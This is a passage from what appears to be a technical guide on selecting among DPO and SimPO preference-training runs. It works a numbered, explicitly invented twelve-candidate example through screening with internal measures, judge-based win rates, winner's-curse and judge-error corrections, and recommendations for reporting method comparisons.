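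Other results also show large gains in judge accuracy leading to better policies. Raychev and colleagues compared 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judges before and after training on story preferences. The policy trained with the untrained judge peaked at 476 Elo points, and the one trained with the trained judge peaked at 961, although the advantage of trained reasoning judges had disappeared by the end of the run. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) improved a 27-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 3.9 points on human-verified examples, then used the judge from before and after this improvement to label preference pairs for DPO. The improved judge's labels produced the better policy on all three tests.

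A judge whose accuracy is well above the floor can still miss an important flaw. Tamber and colleagues trained their judges on preferences and leaks but not on omissions, which were too rare in the labels. With the most accurate judge, the Nemotron policy's leak rate fell from 56.1% to 27.8%, but the share of responses that left out needed information rose from 53.4% to 62.4%. When the judge's instructions included human comments, leaks fell almost as far, to 28.6%, and omissions fell slightly, to 51.2%.

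## A selection procedure, worked through with numbers

Internal measures are useful for finding broken runs but poor at ranking the runs that work. A developer can therefore use them to discard candidates, then choose among the rest by the text they generate. The invented example below applies this procedure's five steps to twelve candidates. All twelve start from the same supervised fine-tuned model. Six use DPO and six use SimPO, with various hyperparameters.

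### Fix the target, the baseline and the prompts

Before training, the developer writes down which external score will decide the choice. Benchmarks disagree about the best settings, so a developer who decides afterwards can pick one that favours a preferred candidate. In this example, the developer will choose the candidate with the highest win rate against the starting model on prompts like those users send, as long as its IFEval score doesn't fall by more than 2 points.

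The starting model is the natural baseline because preference training can make a model worse. If most candidates lose to it, either training has failed or the judge doesn't suit the task, and the developer needs to know which. In *LSC-DPO*, every preference-trained model scored below the starting model on Arena-Hard, possibly because the paper used a new judge after OpenAI retired the original. Developers should record the judge's exact version and save every response, so that a new judge can score the old responses.

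The developer also needs to test the judge by having it compare two sets of responses sampled from the starting model. On 800 prompts, the win rate should fall between about 46.5% and 53.5%. A rate outside that range suggests a fault, such as a bias towards whichever response comes first.

Finally, the developer sets aside three groups of prompts that do not overlap with each other or with the training data. The example uses 100 prompts for screening, 800 for choosing between finalists and 1,000 for confirmation.

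### Reject broken runs with internal measures

The developer pauses all twelve runs after a third of training. For the next table, the developer computes accuracy, margin and chosen reward from the implicit reward, in nats, on the same 1,000 held-out pairs. Estimating the KL divergence requires some generated text but no judge. The win rates come from the 100 screening prompts.

| Candidate | Method | Accuracy | Margin | Chosen reward | KL divergence | Repetitive responses | Win rate |
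|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | DPO | 58% | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0% | 53% |
| B | DPO | 62% | 6 | −4 | 4 | 1% | 59% |
| C | DPO | 65% | 11 | −9 | 9 | 1% | 64% |
| D | DPO | 67% | 17 | −15 | 15 | 1% | 66% |
| E | DPO | 69% | 26 | −27 | 25 | 2% | 61% |
| F | DPO | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| G | SimPO | 61% | 5 | −6 | 5 | 0% | 57% |
| H | SimPO | 64% | 10 | −12 | 10 | 1% | 63% |
| I | SimPO | 67% | 16 | −19 | 17 | 1% | 65% |
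| J | SimPO | 70% | 29 | −35 | 31 | 2% | 67% |
| K | SimPO | 74% | 61 | −640 | 410 | 1% | 9% |
| L | SimPO | 72% | 48 | −52 | 44 | 31% | 24% |

The table is complete so that the criteria can be compared, but the procedure rejects F and K before they generate any text.

F has an accuracy of 50% and a margin of zero because a typo made its learning rate a hundred times too small. An accuracy far below 50% would more likely mean that the code had swapped the chosen and rejected responses. This check works only for offline training, since online policies can have near-chance accuracy and still produce good responses.

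K's chosen responses average 200 tokens and have lost 640 nats, or 3.2 nats per token, so a typical token is now about 25 times less likely. The other working candidates also have negative chosen rewards, but none has lost more than about a quarter of a nat per token. Losses that small are normal, and some of the best summarisation policies had negative chosen rewards. A limit of 1 nat per token would separate K from the others here, though no study has established a general threshold.

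The developer should compute these numbers with one script instead of copying them from training logs, because logged values differ in scale between libraries and methods. Every margin should be zero when the script scores the starting model against itself; otherwise, the score definition is wrong.

It's easy to reject too many candidates at this step. J has a larger margin and a lower chosen reward than most candidates, but neither is a reason to reject it. Reading ten responses from each rejected candidate will usually show whether the rejection was right.

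### Screen the survivors with a small sample

The ten remaining candidates answer the same 100 prompts. L fails immediately because 31% of its responses are repetitive. Testing for repetition alone is not enough, because K would have passed while writing strings of unrelated words. Li and colleagues also measured how unlikely the samples were under the starting model, using the average loss per token. When they tripled the SimPO training of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, this loss rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats, although almost none of the responses were repetitive.

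The best half (J, D, I, C and H) continue to the end of training. The screening can't show which of the five is best, because with 100 prompts each win rate has a standard error of almost 5 points, and the order can still change later in training. Training all twelve candidates for a third of a run and these five for the remaining two-thirds takes the equivalent of about 7.3 full runs, instead of 12.

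E missed the cut by only 2 points, which may be due to chance. A developer with enough resources should finish training one discarded candidate. If that candidate beats most of the finalists, the screening was too early or used too few prompts.

### Test the finalists in full

The next table shows the results at the end of training, ordered by accuracy. The procedure would produce only the five win rates marked with an asterisk. The others show how much choosing by a different criterion would have lowered the win rate.

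| Candidate | Accuracy | Margin | Win rate, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 76% | 88 | 7.0% |
| L | 74% | 97 | 12.0% |
| J | 72% | 51 | 55.0%* |
| E | 71% | 44 | 53.0% |
| I | 69% | 29 | 68.5%* |
| D | 69% | 30 | 64.5%* |
| C | 67% | 20 | 67.0%* |
| H | 66% | 18 | 65.5%* |
| B | 65% | 12 | 63.0% |
| G | 63% | 9 | 61.0% |
| A | 61% | 5 | 58.0% |
| F | 50% | 0 | 50.0% |

Accuracy puts A, G, B, H and C in the right order but misranks the candidates that trained harder. The example's counts of three broken runs and two over-optimised ones are arbitrary, and a real search might have none.

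J led the screening with 67% but finished at 55%. The fall is about 2.4 standard errors, which suggests over-optimisation, so the developer also runs the full test on J's checkpoint from a third of the way through training. That checkpoint scores 64.0%, better than the final J but below the other four finalists. Other finalists may also have peaked before the end, so their intermediate checkpoints are worth testing if there is enough compute.

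Method I leads method C by 1.5 points. If I beats the baseline on 130 prompts where C does not, and C beats it on 118 where I does not, the paired standard error is about 2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Method I leads method J by 13.5 points, which is more than five standard errors.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The candidate with the highest measured score has usually had some luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a formula for the average overstatement when a developer picks the best-measured of $K$ candidates (*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026)):

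$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected largest value among $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.63 for twelve draws. If the candidates' true win rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner's score is on average about 6 points too high with 100 prompts per candidate and about 1 point too high with 800. The overstatement is smaller if every candidate answers the same prompts.

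The win rates of the four leading finalists have a standard deviation of 1.75 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the spread is close to what independent sampling errors would produce if all four were equally good.

Chang and colleagues measured this bias for checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning. They split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain came from reusing the questions.

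They also varied the number of validation questions. The table shows how many points more or less accurate the chosen checkpoint was than the last one on separate test questions. The larger pool covers 12 of the training runs.

| Validation questions | Mathematics, 60 runs | Larger pool of school mathematics, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| 64 | −0.26 | – |
| 128 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
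| 256 | −0.07 | – |
| 305–313 | +0.01 | – |
| 512 | – | +0.27 |
| 1,024 | – | +0.35 |

With 32 questions, choosing a checkpoint was on average slightly worse than not choosing. With 1,024 questions, the gain was 0.35 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. When candidates are this close, the choice made with a small validation set mostly reflects chance. Preference-trained candidates can differ by much more than these checkpoints, and then fewer prompts are enough to find a good one.

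A developer who has saved every verdict can estimate the overstatement without new responses. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) draw many random samples of a benchmark's tasks and rank all the models on each one. For 800 prompts, each sample would have about 410. They average how far each sample's winner scores above its own score on the full set, then scale that average down to match the full number of tasks. The leader's score was about 0.5 points too high on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and 3.9 points too high on a test with 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement takes roughly four times as many tasks. The method accounts for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains, but not for variation from generating new responses or running the judge again.

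### Confirm on fresh prompts with a second judge

The simplest remedy is to test the leading candidates again on prompts that played no part in choosing them. In the example, I and C answer the 1,000 confirmation prompts:

| Candidate | First test | Fresh prompts, same judge | Fresh prompts, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 68.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| C | 67.0% | 66.8% | 65.1% |

The second judge comes from a different model family, so a preference for one family's style is less likely to affect both results. With this judge, C now leads by 1.7 points, which is still within the noise. Both candidates clearly beat the starting model.

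The developer should decide in advance how to break a tie. In this example, the tie goes to the policy with the lower KL divergence, provided it meets the IFEval condition, because a smaller change puts fewer of the model's existing abilities at risk. At the end of training, KL divergence is 16 nats for C and 28 for I, so the procedure selects C.

If the two judges had ranked I and C in opposite orders by wide margins, more prompts would not have helped. Mahadik and colleagues recommend treating such a choice as dependent on the evaluation and adding human assessment before any consequential deployment.

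People can also measure how often the judge is wrong. Suppose they compare 300 of C's responses with the starting model's, and the judge agrees with them on 80% of the pairs where they prefer C and 70% of the pairs where they prefer the starting model. If $\hat p$ is the judge's win rate and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are these two rates of agreement, the corrected win rate is

$$\frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.651 + 0.70 - 1}{0.70 + 0.80 - 1} \approx 70\%$$

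*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a correction of this kind with confidence intervals. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction can mislead when a developer applies one candidate's agreement rates to another. With C's rates, candidate I would have a corrected win rate of 66.8%. But if the judge recognised only 76% of candidate I's real wins, the corrected figure would be 72.6%, ahead of C. With 300 labels per candidate, the estimate of this recognition rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the labels couldn't reliably detect that it differs from C's.

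Fiedler found an actual case, on biology questions, where using the same agreement rates for both models gave a confident lead to the wrong one. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator of the formula, a standard measure of a test's quality, was only 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. To settle a close choice with human labels, the developer needs labels for each finalist or direct human comparisons of their responses.

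### What each criterion would have chosen

The next table uses the win rates on 800 prompts. The last column leaves out F, K and L, the broken runs.

| Criterion | Choice | Win rate | Regret, all twelve | Regret, nine working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | K | 7.0% | 1.00 | – |
| Largest margin | L | 12.0% | 0.92 | – |
| Highest accuracy or margin, after rejecting broken runs | J | 55.0% | 0.22 | 0.87 |
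| The procedure | C | 67.0% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Rejecting broken runs prevents a disastrous choice, but accuracy and margin still choose an over-optimised policy. J's regret looks modest among all twelve candidates only because K is so bad. The procedure's regret among the working candidates is 0.10, or 1.5 points, and may not be a real loss, because candidate C did better than candidate I on the fresh prompts.

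### When generation is too costly to test widely

Developers should check how much computing time evaluation would take before assuming it is too much. Even the thorough evaluation by Mahadik and colleagues took only 29% of their total, though evaluating agents on long tasks takes much more.

When the number of responses is limited, testing every candidate equally is wasteful. Suppose a developer can collect 600 responses from twelve candidates. Equal shares give 50 prompts each and a standard error of about 6.7 points. Alternatively, all twelve can answer the same 15 prompts, the best six can answer 30 more, and the best three another 80. This also takes 600 responses, but the last three candidates answer 125 prompts each, which lowers their standard error to about 4.3 points. Fifteen prompts are enough to find a collapsed model, but with so few, a good model may also be eliminated.

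This scheme, called sequential halving, has worked well in much larger searches. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) used a version of it to search more than 2,000 publicly shared models from four families. Every surviving model answered the same questions, and the first round cut each pool to 100 models. With an average of 50 questions per model, the chosen model's average rank was between 1.6 and 3.6, compared with 17 to 115 when all models were tested equally. But the search was easier than a typical hyperparameter search, because most of the models were poor or broken and the questions had right answers. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) reports that a similar scheme came close to the best available LoRA adapter with less than half the evaluation budget of equal testing.

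A developer who can't generate even a few dozen responses per candidate should lean towards less training, because the curve that Rafailov and colleagues fitted to their summarisation runs suggests that stopping too early does less harm than stopping far too late. The hidden-state shift that Li and colleagues tracked may also be a sign of collapse before it appears in any text.

### What a comparison of methods should report

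When a paper claims that one method is better than another, the result depends on how it searched for each method's settings as well as on the losses. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends giving every method, including the baselines, the same kind of search and the same budget, and reporting both. Preference-training papers do not always do this. In its experiments on Anthropic's data, *LSC-DPO* lists several values for each of its own control settings, but takes the method-specific settings of two close competitors from their original papers. Those settings may not suit a different model, because settings transferred badly in other DPO experiments.

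The size of the search affects which method wins. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which studied algorithms for control tasks instead of language models, found that a search can find strong settings long before the ranking of the algorithms becomes stable. Scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds in 92% of cases. The paper suggests 25 to 50 trials per method as a compromise. The 4-billion-parameter DPO runs of Mahadik and colleagues took about 100 GPU-hours each, so 25 trials would take about 2,500 GPU-hours per method. Few research teams have that much compute, so it is more important for papers to state how many settings they tried for each method.

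Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that the reported score should describe the whole process of tuning with a given budget and then deploying the result. After tuning, they keep the shortlist fixed and repeatedly split a separate set of test items in two. They use one part to weight the shortlisted candidates and the other to score the weighted result. This gives a score for each tuning budget, so readers can see whether a method wins only after an unusually long search.

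A comparison should also include:

- The number of runs that collapsed, with their scores. Leaving them out hides how risky a method is.
- The exact score behind any accuracy or margin, including the reference model, whether the code summed or averaged over tokens, and whether it multiplied by $\beta$.
- The judge's version and prompt, the baseline, the sampling settings and the generated responses themselves.
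- Which prompts the researchers used for tuning, and the final results on different ones.
- Several seeds for each method's chosen setting, and paired confidence intervals for the differences.
- The judge's error rates for each method's responses, if people labelled any of them.

A claimed lead should be larger than the amount by which luck inflates the winner's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the top score rose 13 times in 2025. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimate that the current leaders' scores are 0.9 points too high, and 7 of the 13 increases were smaller than that.
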